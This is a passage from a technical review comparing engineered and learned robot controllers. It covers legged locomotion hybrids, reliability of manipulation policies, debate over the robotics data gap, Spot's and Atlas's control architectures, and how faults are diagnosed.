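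The hybrid's lead on such terrain did not last. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) compared it with a newer, fully learned controller on a simulated ANYmal. The learned controller kept to the commanded speed much more closely, except when crossing gaps slowly, where the robot hesitated under both controllers. Part of the hybrid's problem was that its steps were engineered to have a fixed rhythm, so at higher speeds the footholds were further apart and harder to reach.

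Other hybrids keep MPC as the main controller and use a network to correct it. *RL-augmented Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Kamohara, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a two-legged robot that could not see the ground. An RL policy adjusted the MPC's predicted accelerations, the path of the swinging foot and the timing of the steps. On stairs with 10-centimetre steps, the combination succeeded in 86% of trials, compared with 1% for MPC alone and 15% for RL alone.

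The researchers switched the corrections on and off to see which ones mattered. Adjusting only the foot's path gave 74%, while adjusting the accelerations, the timing or both without changing the foot's path gave 1% or 2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from lifting the foot differently after it had hit a step, and little from a better model of the body. The plain MPC moved the foot along a preset curve, which was bound to fail on high steps. The 15% for RL also looks low, given that ANYmal had climbed real stairs with a learned policy years earlier, though on four legs. The RL policy that scored 15% used a standard set of rewards, and more work on it might have narrowed the gap.

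Kim and colleagues tested a similar idea on a real Go1. One network corrected the footsteps and another estimated the forces missing from the MPC's model. The robot fell under plain MPC when it carried 6 kilograms, half its own weight, on its head. With both corrections, it stayed up and withstood kicks. The team then hung weights on the legs on one side, a load that none of the controllers had been trained with. This made a policy trained entirely by RL much worse at following speed commands but hardly affected the hybrid.

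The simulated tests also included loads up to 25% heavier than any in training. On rough ground with the heaviest load, the hybrid succeeded in 58% of trials, the RL policy in 28% and plain MPC in none. Counting only falls would have been misleading, because the RL policy often avoided falling by barely moving. Its average speed error was 0.8 metres per second when the commanded speed was 1 metre per second.

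Newer hybrids aim at flexibility. In *RGB*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) leave a trained walking policy unchanged and use sampling-based MPC to search for improvements near its output. On a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, this corrected a steady drift to one side and let engineers add new goals without retraining. When a robot has 29 joints, random search alone wastes most of its samples on falls, but the policy starts the search near movements that work. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) reports that another combination of learning and MPC worked on real hardware without domain randomisation. Stepping patterns without a fixed rhythm emerged in its tests, which covered robots of 50 to 120 kilograms, all on flat ground.

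### What a decisive comparison would need

None of these studies settles the question. The Spot result was not compared with an engineered controller designed to run fast. The Go1 benchmark and the drone study with equal tuning took place entirely in simulation. Song and colleagues used a real drone, but they trained their policy with random variation in drag and thrust, which neither version of MPC took into account.

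A better test would use one real robot and give both sides the same sensors and the same measurements of its motor limits and delays. Specialists in each method would get equal time to develop controllers for the same stated objective, and would report separately the computing used beforehand and on board. The engineered side should be free to use sampling-based MPC, so that it can pursue the task directly instead of tracking a plan. After both teams had finished, a third group would choose the loads, pushes and surfaces, run enough trials to estimate failure rates, and measure how well the robot did the task as well as whether it fell.

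To test the explanation that engineers can model the body but not the surroundings, the experiment would also have to vary the accuracy of the body model while the robot stays on a flat floor. If RL kept its lead even with an accurate model, the cause would have to be the objective or the search. If RL led only when the model was less accurate, the cause would still be modelling difficulty, but with the robot rather than its surroundings. Existing results suggest that both the objective and modelling difficulty matter. The drone's timetable failed partly because it was the wrong objective and partly because nobody had modelled the air and the battery well enough to fly at full thrust.

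## Are learned manipulation policies general and reliable enough?

Engineers have no good model of a crumpled shirt or a full sink, so the case for learning depends on whether data can substitute for one. Data can do so only if the trained policies succeed often enough to be useful, including in places and with objects that weren't in the training data.

### Sixty-one actions in a row

Small failure rates matter because household tasks take many actions. If any failure ends the run, a robot that is 99% reliable per action finishes only 54% of its attempts at Figure's 61-action dishwasher task. At 99.9% per action, it finishes 94%. A household that runs its dishwasher every day would have about 14 failed loads a month at 99% and two at 99.9%. To finish 99% of its runs, the robot could fail only once in about 6,000 actions.

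This arithmetic assumes that failures are independent and equally likely at every step, but real failures tend to cluster. Suppose a robot never fails in half of all kitchens and fails at 2% of its actions in the other half, where the light is poor. Its average success rate is still 99% per action, but it finishes every run in the well-lit kitchens and 29% of runs in the poorly lit ones, or 65% overall.

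Recovery can change the result much more. If the robot notices and corrects nine out of ten failures, only 0.1% of actions end the run, and the success rate rises from 54% to 94%. This works only for failures the robot can undo, such as a dropped spoon but not a smashed glass. Distribution shift lowers the success rate, because one error makes the next more likely.

### Blind trials at Toyota Research Institute

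The most careful published test is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), which measures how much training on many tasks helps with any one of them. The team, at Toyota Research Institute, pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which included more than 500 of its own tasks and public robot data. For each test task, it fine-tuned this policy by continuing its training on demonstrations of that task alone, then compared the result with a policy trained from scratch on the same demonstrations.

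The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. The evaluators did not know which policy was in control, and the order was random. An overlay on the camera image helped them put the objects in the same places for every policy. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the recordings, and in 2.3% of those they disagreed about whether the robot had succeeded. Precautions like these matter because an evaluator who hopes the new policy will win may place a mug slightly more helpfully for it.

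On tasks included in pretraining, the fine-tuned policy was clearly better than the single-task policy in two of three real-robot tasks and about equal in the third. When the team changed the objects or the robot's workstation, success fell on most tasks. In simulation, pretraining gave a clear advantage in 10 of 16 tasks under these changed conditions, compared with 3 of 16 under the original ones. On real robots, the advantage was clear in only two of five tasks. The evidence that broad training makes a policy more robust to such changes therefore comes mostly from simulation.

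The team also designed five long real-world tasks that were absent from the pretraining data, including installing a bicycle rotor and cutting an apple into slices. In four of the five, the fine-tuned policy completed more of the steps than the policy trained from scratch. The policy trained from scratch never finished setting a breakfast table. A pretrained policy still needed demonstrations of that task, but it did better with only 15% of them. Without any fine-tuning, the pretrained policy did worse than the single-task policies in three of eight real-world comparisons on familiar tasks and better in none. The team later found an error in its data processing that may have lowered the pretrained policy's performance.

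The absolute success rates mean little, because the team deliberately made the tasks hard enough for policies to fail about half the time. Fifty trials would also be too few to establish high reliability. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. If a robot succeeds in all of n independent trials, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Fifty consecutive successes are therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 consecutive successes.

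### Reaching 99% on practised tasks

Generalist, a robotics company, introduced its GEN-1 model in April 2026. It pretrained the model on more than half a million hours of recordings from people wearing low-cost devices, with no robot data at all. It then adapted the model to each task with about an hour of robot data. The company compared it with GEN-0, its model from November 2025, and with a version that had no pretraining:

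| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist does not give the number of trials behind these rates, but it published videos of long runs without human intervention. In these runs, the robots folded 86 T-shirts, folded 200 boxes and packed more than 1,800 blocks in a row. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time has a 42% chance of folding 86 shirts without a failure and a 13% chance of folding 200 boxes. It has almost no chance of packing 1,800 blocks, so if every block in that run was a success, the failure rate was probably below 0.2%. However, the robots may have failed and corrected themselves during these runs, and Generalist may have chosen its best runs to publish.

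The robots were also fast, folding a box in 12.1 seconds compared with about 34 for GEN-0. Generalist attributes the speed partly to reinforcement learning, so imitation alone does not explain the results. It says some tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and it gives no separate rates for unfamiliar places or objects.

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found similar rates elsewhere. A robot from the company DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a success rate of 99.4% and no human intervention. In three months of commercial work, DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels, of which 99% met the quality standard and about 2,000 did not. In interviews, roboticists put the reliability of warehouse robots that pick up varied goods above 99% and possibly at 99.9%, with a person stepping in when the robot can't handle an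 item.

Success rates were lower on harder tasks. Physical Intelligence, the company that developed the π0.5 policy, reported 95% for folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% for items such as jeans. On a set of "Olympic" challenges that included unlocking a door with a key, its robots averaged about 52%, mostly with under nine hours of training data per task.

For towels, boxes and phones, data has replaced hand-written models, so nobody had to describe how a towel folds. But most of these robots repeated one task with similar objects, and factories have long made robots reliable by limiting what can vary. A learned policy allows more variation than a fixture does, but Rivière and Denain found that companies rarely measured how much more.

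### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that in September 2026 Figure tested a new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes its robots had never entered. The humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. They completed 56% of the trials with Helix 2.5, compared with 9% with a version that had not been pretrained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour.

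According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家"考核家务"*, a report by the Chinese news outlet Tencent Technology (腾讯科技), Figure gave no credit for partial success and counted any trial with a safety intervention as a failure. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. If the robot's success rate on this task matched the 56% average, and its attempts at 14 toys were independent, it handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time. The homes and objects were new, but Figure had trained the policy on all three tasks in other places.

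爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials, or about 56%. If the trials were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. It is probably wider, because each home had 14 trials on average and an awkward bed in one home can cause several of them to fail.

According to the same article, the older Helix 02 had the same success rate at a single site where Figure had collected training data. If so, the older model failed in nearly half of its attempts even in familiar surroundings. Rivière and Denain report a comparable result for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which, after training on data from about 104 homes, performed nearly as well as a version trained directly in the test homes. Both comparisons suggest that with enough variety in the training data, an unfamiliar home causes few additional failures, and most of the remaining failures come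 from the difficulty of the task.

Tests in new homes still leave out a lot of variation. Even in a kitchen the robot has never seen, the plates can be in much the same condition as in training. Rivière and Denain point out that nobody had tested kitchen robots on a nearly full dishwasher instead of an empty one, or on dried food instead of fresh.

New tasks are harder for learned policies than new homes. DreamZero, the world action model, finished only 22.5% of its attempts at tasks missing from its training data. Newer models need very little instruction, at least in demos. Generalist says that GEN-1.5, its next model, can learn a task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* describes how researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, which the robot used in the same way. When it got a dustpan instead,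 it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. The article gives no success rates. Generalist itself compares such a short demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already.

Skills can also transfer between robots. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms, although all its folding demonstrations came from much smaller robots, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026).

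Commercial customers still need more than that. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), published in October, describes the same routine for partners in kitchens, factories and laundries. The routine is to collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. Problems included an inside-out garment and an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop. One company had a robot smoothing the edges of machined parts after four days of this. This is faster than writing a model of each part, but someone still has to do the work for every application.

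### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. But he also made the best-known argument that this will take a long time, in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025).

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train large vision-language models. Training robots requires recordings that combine video with motor commands, and the largest such dataset he knew of contained about one year of recordings. Many robots and operators working in parallel had collected it in just under a year. At that pace, collecting as much data as the vision-language models were trained on would take about 100,000 years.

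In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he attributes the same figure to text alone. A simple calculation supports that version. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would read 131 million words a year and about 13 trillion in 100,000 years, which is roughly what large language models of the time trained on.

Goldberg doubts that cheaper sources can supply the missing data. Teleoperation produces only eight hours of data for eight hours of work. YouTube contains about 35,000 years of video, but software can't extract precise finger movements from it. He argues that simulation works for backflips but not for manipulation, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. He goes too far, since Atlas used simulation to learn how to lift a real fridge. His objection is more convincing for tasks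 such as handling thin glass with fingertips.

Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to get robots into commercial use, where they would collect data as they work. Engineers would combine learned components with motion planning, PID, MPC and other methods that they can test and repair separately. The robots would start with jobs in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings do not, then expand to related tasks. Goldberg's examples are Waymo's robot taxis and Ambi's sorting machines, which handled over 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 years of robot data.

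Those figures work out to about 7 seconds per package, or about 520 packages an hour. Goldberg says the machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people then help. Three drops an hour would be a success rate of 99.4%, the same as that of DYNA's napkin robot. That rate would be too low for a 61-action task, but it is high enough for a commercial product when each package is a separate job and a person can deal with the failures.

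The plan's weakness is that working robots repeat the same tasks. Twenty-two years of data on handling parcels contain little about handling shirts or saucepans. Ambi did move from sorting packages to stacking them, a rather different skill, but both tasks involve boxes and bags in a warehouse. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that the quality and diversity of the company's data mattered more than the volume.

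### The debate in Atlanta

Goldberg also moderated a debate on whether data will solve robotics, at a large robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the arguments, appeared in the journal *Science Robotics* on the same day as his essay.

According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for data-driven methods. Rus said that physics provides clean models for controlled environments, but that the models' assumptions fail outside them. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that cored and sliced apples of different sizes and firmness. As the training data grew to cover more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had previously had to program. In long tasks, this ability to recover matters as much as accuracy.

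Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended models. Billard argued that robotics differs from language because real-world data is scarce, simulations are limited and tasks vary endlessly. Park said that principles of motion and force can guide which data to collect. Kaelbling was concerned about safety: "Without models, we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't." A small example comes from Toyota Research Institute, where one fine-tuned policy that was supposed to turn a cup upside down did not move at all in 89 of 200 simulated attempts, although the pretrained policy it came from did much better. Animesh Garg argued for combining data with models, which would help robots handle rare cases missing from the data.

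Rus and Tedrake answered that people have often built things, including sailing ships and engines, before they understood them. The comparison is historically fair, but it does not show that a given machine is safe enough to use. High success rates over many trials can show that a machine is safe enough even without a theory of how it works, but only for conditions like those in the trials.

*Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a roboticist's essay about the debate, puts more weight on the falling cost of collecting data. A mobile four-armed system for recording demonstrations cost a little over $30,000, about as much as a single research arm had cost some years earlier. Hand-held grippers let people record movements without a robot. The essay predicts that data will eventually solve robotics but that human demonstrations will run out, so robots will have to improve through their own practice.

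### Reading time as a unit

Goldberg's estimate depends on a pace of collection that was soon out of date. In November 2025, Generalist had 270,000 hours (31 years) of recordings and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. The company declared that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". At 10,000 hours a week, it would gain 59 years of data per year and take about 1,700 years to reach 100,000 years of data. Figure says it collects 35 minutes of human behaviour every second, which is 2,100 years of data per year. It would reach the same total in 48 years at that rate, or in less than six years if the rate doubled every year. However, most of this data comes from people, whereas Goldberg was counting recordings that include a robot's motor commands.

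A fleet of working robots would also change the figure, since 100,000 robots recording their work around the clock would produce 100,000 years of data in one year. The gap therefore exists partly because too few robots are worth deploying, which is why Goldberg wants engineers to help deploy them.

Comparing robot data with text by the hour is also questionable, because there is no reason to expect an hour of one to be as informative as an hour of the other. An hour of reading is about 15,000 words. An hour of recordings for the 2025 Atlas policy, at 30 actions a second and 45 numbers per action, contains almost five million numbers as well as the camera images. Most of those numbers hardly differ from the ones a thirtieth of a second earlier, so the hour of robot data is not hundreds of times as informative as the hour of reading.

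It is also unclear whether robots need as much data as language models. Language models learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages, none of which helps a robot load a dishwasher. A ten-year-old can load one after about six years of waking experience. Children have evolved abilities and can experiment, so this shows only that the task itself does not require 100,000 years of experience. GEN-1 reached 99% on its three tasks with about 57 years of human recordings, less than a thousandth of Goldberg's figure. That result does not refute him, because he was writing about general-purpose robots, and a robot that achieves 56% in unfamiliar homes is far from general-purpose.

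A better way to estimate the requirement is to measure how errors shrink as data grows. Generalist found that the error of a fine-tuned GEN-0 model followed a formula:

error = (Dc ÷ D)^α

D is the amount of pretraining data, and Dc and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. The exponent, α, matters most. If α is 0.5, four times as much data halves the error, but if α is 0.1, halving it takes 1,024 times as much. Collecting enough data could therefore take months or centuries. The formula also predicts only how closely the model's next action matches a person's, not how often the robot finishes the job. In tests on real robots, more pretraining data raised the success rate, but the best policies also used over 550 hours of data for their specific tasks.

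### Substitutes for robot data

If recordings of people can replace recordings of robots, the gap is already closing fast. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued in his essay *Sporks of AGI* that simulation, human video and hand-held grippers are useful supplements to real robot data but poor substitutes for it.

He argues that a substitute helps a policy only where its differences from the real thing, such as a hand in place of a gripper, do not matter or the network fails to detect them. Larger networks detect such differences better, which leaves fewer cases where the substitute helps. Researchers can hide a difference, for example by editing the hand out of a video, but this also removes information the network could have used. He compares relying on substitutes to learning tennis without playing it.

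Readers' comments on Levine's essay were divided. He replied to one that, of those who found the essay obvious, about half thought it obviously right and the other half obviously wrong. One reader argued that tennis players practise mostly in drills and need only some real matches, so the useful question is how much real data a robot needs. Another pointed out that a robot hand with fingers resembles a human hand more than a simple gripper does, so human data may become a better substitute as robot hands improve.

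Physical Intelligence's own tests of π0.5 support Levine's view that robot data is valuable, even when it comes from other robots. With all its training data, the policy succeeded in 94% of trials in an unfamiliar setting. Without web data, the success rate fell to 74%. Leaving out one of two collections of data from other robots lowered it to 49%, and leaving out the other lowered it to 31%. The full policy scored only 83% in a familiar setting, so the two sets of trials must have differed in difficulty, and only comparisons within each set are informative.

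GEN-1 is the strongest evidence against Levine's view, because its pretraining included no robot data. But Generalist still needed an hour of robot data for each task, which fits Levine's description of human data as a supplement. The dispute has therefore narrowed to how much human data it takes to replace a given amount of robot data. Each participant's answer also suits their business: Physical Intelligence trains on robot data, Generalist records people, and Ambi combines learning with engineering.

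### Measurements that would settle the matter

Toyota Research Institute, Generalist and Figure all compared learned policies with other learned policies. Their results show how often a robot succeeds without an explicit model, but not whether a controller with one would have done better. Researchers could test this by using the same arms, cameras and objects for both kinds of controller, and giving engineers the same number of working days to prepare each. The tasks should range from handling rigid boxes, which contact planners can already do, to handling shirts. If learned policies did better with shirts but not with boxes, the difficulty of modelling would be a good explanation. If they also did better with boxes, the advantage would have to come from something else, such as better perception.

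The tests would have to vary places, objects and tasks separately, because a robot that fails with a new mug in its own laboratory has a different problem from one that fails with a familiar mug in a new kitchen. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark that clearly separates practice from testing. Language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, practise each one five times, and keep only their notes and code. The benchmark then scores them in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. Tests of physical robots need the same separation, with an outside group choosing the homes.

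Showing that a policy is reliable takes many more trials than most laboratories run. Three thousand trials without a failure would support a claim of 99.9% reliability, but only if they took place in many homes, because results from one kitchen are weak evidence about another. Developers should fix the length of a run in advance and report every intervention, the working time between interventions, and any damage. A robot that needs help once a day is useful in a warehouse with staff, but less useful in a house when nobody is home.

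The most useful experiment on the data gap would be to train the same network on different mixtures of human and robot recordings, then measure its success in unfamiliar homes. If ten hours of human data raised success as much as one hour of robot data, Figure's rate of collection would be equivalent to 210 years of robot data per year. But if the value of each extra hour of human data fell towards zero as networks grew, as Levine expects, no amount of human data would close the gap.

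## Which parts are engineered and which learned in working robots

Companies that use robots divide control between engineering and learning. A robot's control software usually has several layers, and the higher layers run more slowly and need to know more about the surroundings. Learning has spread furthest in the layers that use cameras, while engineers still write the loops that drive the motors. Both approaches are used for balance.

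### From motor current to the safety stop

| Layer | Typical rate | What it needs to know about the surroundings | Engineered or learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor current and joint loops | Thousands to tens of thousands of times a second | Nothing | Engineered |
| State estimation | At least as often as the balance layer needs it | Which feet are gripping the ground | Either |
| Balance | 50 to 1,000 times a second | Where the ground is, and any load on the robot | Either |
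| Motion of hands and body | From about once to 200 times a second | Where objects are, or camera images of them | Increasingly learned |
| Choice of task | Every few seconds or less often | What is in the scene and what people want | A person or a learned model |
| Safety stop | Ready at all times | Whether someone is too close or has pressed the button | Engineered |

The rate for the motors comes from Morgenstein, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, who gave a webinar on getting learned policies to work on real robots. Under such a policy, he explains, the joint loop usually computes this torque:

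torque = Kp × (standing angle + scale × network output − measured angle) − Kd × angular velocity

Moving the network's term out of the brackets gives the same torque in another form:

torque = [Kp × (standing angle − measured angle) − Kd × angular velocity] + Kp × scale × network output

The part in square brackets changes every time the motor's own software runs, but the last term changes only when the policy runs, about 50 times a second. If the motor software runs 40,000 times a second, it makes 800 corrections for each new output from the policy.

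The first form suggests stiff gains, which make the joint follow its target closely. Morgenstein prefers the second form and softer gains, because a policy in training has to explore. Suppose a motor can produce at most 100 newton-metres. With Kp at 500, any target more than 0.2 radians from the measured angle calls for full torque, so most random variations of the action have the same effect and the policy learns little from them. With Kp at 50, the useful range is ten times as wide.

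His rule of thumb is to set Kp so that an error as large as the joint's whole range produces maximum torque, and to set Kd to about a twentieth of Kp. For a joint with a range of 2 radians, that gives a Kp of 50 and a Kd of 2.5. With these gains, the elbow from the first example would overshoot its target by about 44%, so the policy has to learn some of the braking that the joint loop used to do. For Atlas's acrobatics, Sleiman and colleagues instead used gains that avoid overshoot.

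State estimation calculates quantities that no sensor measures directly, such as the robot's speed over the ground. If a foot stands still and a 0.9-metre leg turns about it at 0.5 radians per second, the trunk moves at 0.45 metres per second. But if the foot is slipping backwards at 0.1 metres per second, the trunk moves at only 0.35 metres per second. The estimator must therefore account for which feet are gripping, although it otherwise deals only with the robot's body.

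An engineer can combine such calculations with the inertial sensor in a Kalman filter, which Morgenstein says takes a week or two to write and test. Setting up a small network to estimate speed, foot height and contact takes perhaps an afternoon. He says explicit estimation almost always works better than giving the policy a history of measurements and hoping it infers the speed, though this is a practitioner's advice, not the result of a controlled comparison. Lee and colleagues' ANYmal crossed mud and snow with a policy that received two seconds of past measurements, but that policy had learned from a teacher with perfect information.

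### Spot's production controller

Boston Dynamics has published an unusually full account of how the control of its four-legged commercial robot, Spot, changed. Customers use Spot for jobs such as inspecting factories and decommissioning nuclear plants, and by the time of the account the robots had walked more than 250,000 kilometres. Boston Dynamics says some of the conditions they meet are hard to observe and model accurately. For example, one customer's inspection route crosses the edge of a container for liquids, where the floor may be wet or greasy.

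Spot's engineers had the robot consider many stepping patterns at once instead of giving MPC a single one. In less than a millisecond, its software evaluated dozens of MPC solutions, each with its own planned steps, which took account of things like rough ground and obstacles. On a staircase, one solution might have the robot take a long step that lands near the edge of a stair, and another might have it take two shorter steps that land further in. The robot carried out the solution that a scoring system rated highest.

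With this controller, Spot went hundreds of hours between falls on average. The company does not say how difficult the ground was, but the figure shows that engineered walking was dependable enough for a commercial product. But solving so many problems in parallel took computing power, time and energy, and changing the scoring to prevent one kind of fall risked making the robot worse elsewhere. A heavier penalty for stepping near edges, for example, might help on stairs but make Spot hesitate on a metal grating.

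In release 4.0 of Spot's software, a policy trained with RL took over the choice from the scoring system. An MPC layer beneath it still computes the movements, but the robot no longer has to run many copies of that layer in parallel. The engineers kept the part of the controller that already worked well and applied learning to the strategy, which was harder to program.

The team trained the policy with data from more than a million simulations with random stair dimensions, ground roughness and friction. They rewarded it for following navigation commands without falling or bumping the robot's body into the terrain. They then tested the policy in increasingly difficult simulated scenarios, for example by lowering the friction until the robot could no longer cross reliably. The policy had to improve on specific problems without getting worse in hundreds of scenarios that the old controller handled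 well.

Next, the policy went to a fleet of test robots that run day and night on stairs, on various floors and in simulated weather, for more than 2,000 hours a week in total. If Spot fell once every 400 hours, the fleet would record about five falls a week. Software that halved the rate would reduce that to two or three, a difference that could easily be luck. Over ten weeks the totals would be about 50 and 25, which would be much harder to attribute to chance. One robot would have to walk continuously for more than two years to collect as much evidence.

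When a robot fell, engineers tried to reproduce the fall in simulation and added it to the training or testing scenarios. Customers received the policy after it had run for thousands of hours in simulation and on real robots. Boston Dynamics says Spot now falls less often, even on very slippery or irregular ground, but gives no new figure for the time between falls.

Boston Dynamics acknowledges that the hybrid controller's main weakness is that it largely inherits the limits of its engineered model. If the model assumes a regular stepping rhythm, the policy can choose among rhythmic steps but cannot scramble onto a high ledge. In experiments, the company combined a learned policy with a model-based controller that did not assume a regular rhythm, and Spot climbed boxes more than 70 centimetres high. The company also began selling researchers a kit that gives their software direct control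 of the joints. The kit's first customer, now called the RAI Institute, used it to develop faster gaits.

### Atlas on wheels and in the factory

In November 2026 Boston Dynamics showed Atlas rolling on wheels instead of feet. The robot combined model-based motor control with whole-body RL, according to a Robot Report article quoted in Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026). An adapter fixed a scooter wheel to each ankle motor. In the simulator, the controls engineer Andy Wu replaced the feet with wheels and described each wheel as an ankle that can turn endlessly. Atlas learned its movements in the simulator before performing them in the real world.

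Atlas landed a 360-degree spinning jump on its first attempt, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026). Wu was surprised that Atlas had also learned in training to roll during a sideways dash. The easy conversion to wheels suggests that changing a robot's body need not create a large modelling problem, at least when the new part is a rigid wheel on a well-understood motor.

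The article quoted by Slashdot goes further and concludes that combining the two methods makes the robot more agile than either would alone. Neither account describes testing the methods separately, so the video is weak evidence for this claim. The company built the wheeled version to test the motors and control software and has no plans to sell it.

Atlas is meant for commercial work in factories, and CBS News' *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory* covers its training at a Hyundai plant. Ambi's warehouse parcel sorters also combine learned and engineered parts, but they are fixed in place and need no balance layer, so their makers avoid one of the hardest choices in designing a humanoid.

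The main robots discussed so far divide the work in these ways:

| Robot | Balance | Motion | Choice of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal on stairs, 2021 | Learned | Learned | Speed command |
| Atlas doing parkour, 2021 | MPC | Engineered library, adjusted by MPC | Engineers' map |
| Atlas with a plank, 2023 | MPC | Engineered reference motions | Engineers |
| Spot before release 4.0 | MPC | Scoring of many step plans | Navigation commands |
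| Spot with release 4.0 | MPC | Learned choice of steps | Navigation commands |
| Spot stacking tyres | Learned | Search in a simulator | Researchers |
| Atlas sorting parts, 2025 | MPC | Learned from demonstrations | Written prompt for each stage |
| Atlas lifting a fridge, 2026 | Learned | Learned from an animation | Engineers |
| Atlas on wheels, 2026 | Learned, with engineered motor control | Learned | Engineers |
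| Figure's Helix 02, 2026 | Learned | Learned | Learned, from instructions |

Spot appears three times, each time with a different division between engineered and learned parts, so the robot's body does not determine where engineering should end. People still choose the task in nearly every row. Even Helix 02, which can break an instruction into steps, gets the instruction from a person.

### Speed and hard limits

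A motor loop that updates 40,000 times a second has 25 microseconds for each update. The PD formula needs only a few arithmetic operations, but Figure's balancing network has 10 million parameters. At one multiplication and one addition per parameter, each update would take 20 million operations, or 800 billion a second at the motor loop's speed. A much smaller network could keep up, but it would have little to improve, because sensors measure the current directly and its physics is well understood. Hwangbo and colleagues' network for ANYmal's motors ran only in the simulator and did not replace the loops inside the real motors.

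Engineered layers can also enforce limits that a reward only encourages. Suppose a policy loses 10 points for a collision and gains half a point for taking a risky short cut. If the short cut causes a collision 1% of the time, the average penalty is 0.1 points, so training will favour the short cut. Raising the penalty makes such choices rarer but does not rule them out. Software beneath the policy can cap the torque at 100 newton-metres, whatever the network outputs.

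A cap works well for a quantity that the joint can measure, but limits that involve people are harder. To keep a moving hand 20 centimetres from someone's face, the robot first has to find the face. It also has to start braking early, because a hand that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared travels 10 centimetres before it stops. An optimiser can treat the distance as a strict constraint, but the robot will keep that distance only as far as its model and measurements are right. There may also be no motion that satisfies every constraint, as happened when researchers pushed the humanoid Nadia too hard. Engineers have to decide what the robot should do in that case.

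### Finding and repairing a fault

If a worn knee motor delivers only 70% of the torque that the software commands, the fault appears in the joint loop as a growing gap between the target and measured angles. An engineer can plot both angles, test the motor on its own and replace it.

With MPC, the engineer can compare the controller's prediction with the result. If the model predicted that the leg would accelerate at 10 radians per second squared and the measured value is 7, the knee is an obvious part to check. Until someone replaces the motor, lowering one torque limit in the optimiser may stop the robot from planning jumps it can no longer make.

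A policy trained with RL usually provides no such prediction. The log contains its inputs and outputs, but engineers can't trace its choice of a certain step to a line of code. They can weaken the same motor in the simulator and check whether the simulated robot falls in the same way. If it does, they retrain the policy with weak motors included. Engineers trained Atlas's fridge policy with motors of varying strength, so it may compensate for some wear by itself. This is useful during a shift, but it could hide the fault until the motor gets much worse.

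Engineers repair policies that learn from demonstrations differently, by giving them new examples. When the lid of a bin fell shut and the 2025 Atlas could not recover, the team recorded examples of reopening it. With a world model such as DreamZero, engineers can watch the predicted video to see whether the prediction or the movement was wrong, but correcting a bad prediction still takes more training.

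Retraining also changes the network's behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault, so the engineers have to repeat the old tests. This takes computing time, and the results need careful interpretation. If the engineers compare the old and new policies in 300 scenarios and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 15 scenarios will appear to have got worse by chance alone.

Engineered software has a milder version of the same problem. Changing Spot's scoring could also cause trouble elsewhere, and the teams at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge still had bugs after months of testing. Readable code makes the cause of a fault easier to find, but the repair may still affect other parts of the system. The joint loop is easy to repair mainly because it does one small job.

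Dividing a robot's control system into layers makes faults easier to locate, even when some of the layers are learned. If Spot's MPC places the feet at the policy's targets and the robot still trips, the targets were probably wrong. If the feet land somewhere else, the fault may lie in the MPC, the state estimate or the motors. A single network from camera to motor would have no such intermediate targets to check.

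It is less clear how a learned controller will behave when a motor fails completely. Wu told The Robot Report that he plans to study this next with Atlas.

### Stopping a robot that has to keep balancing

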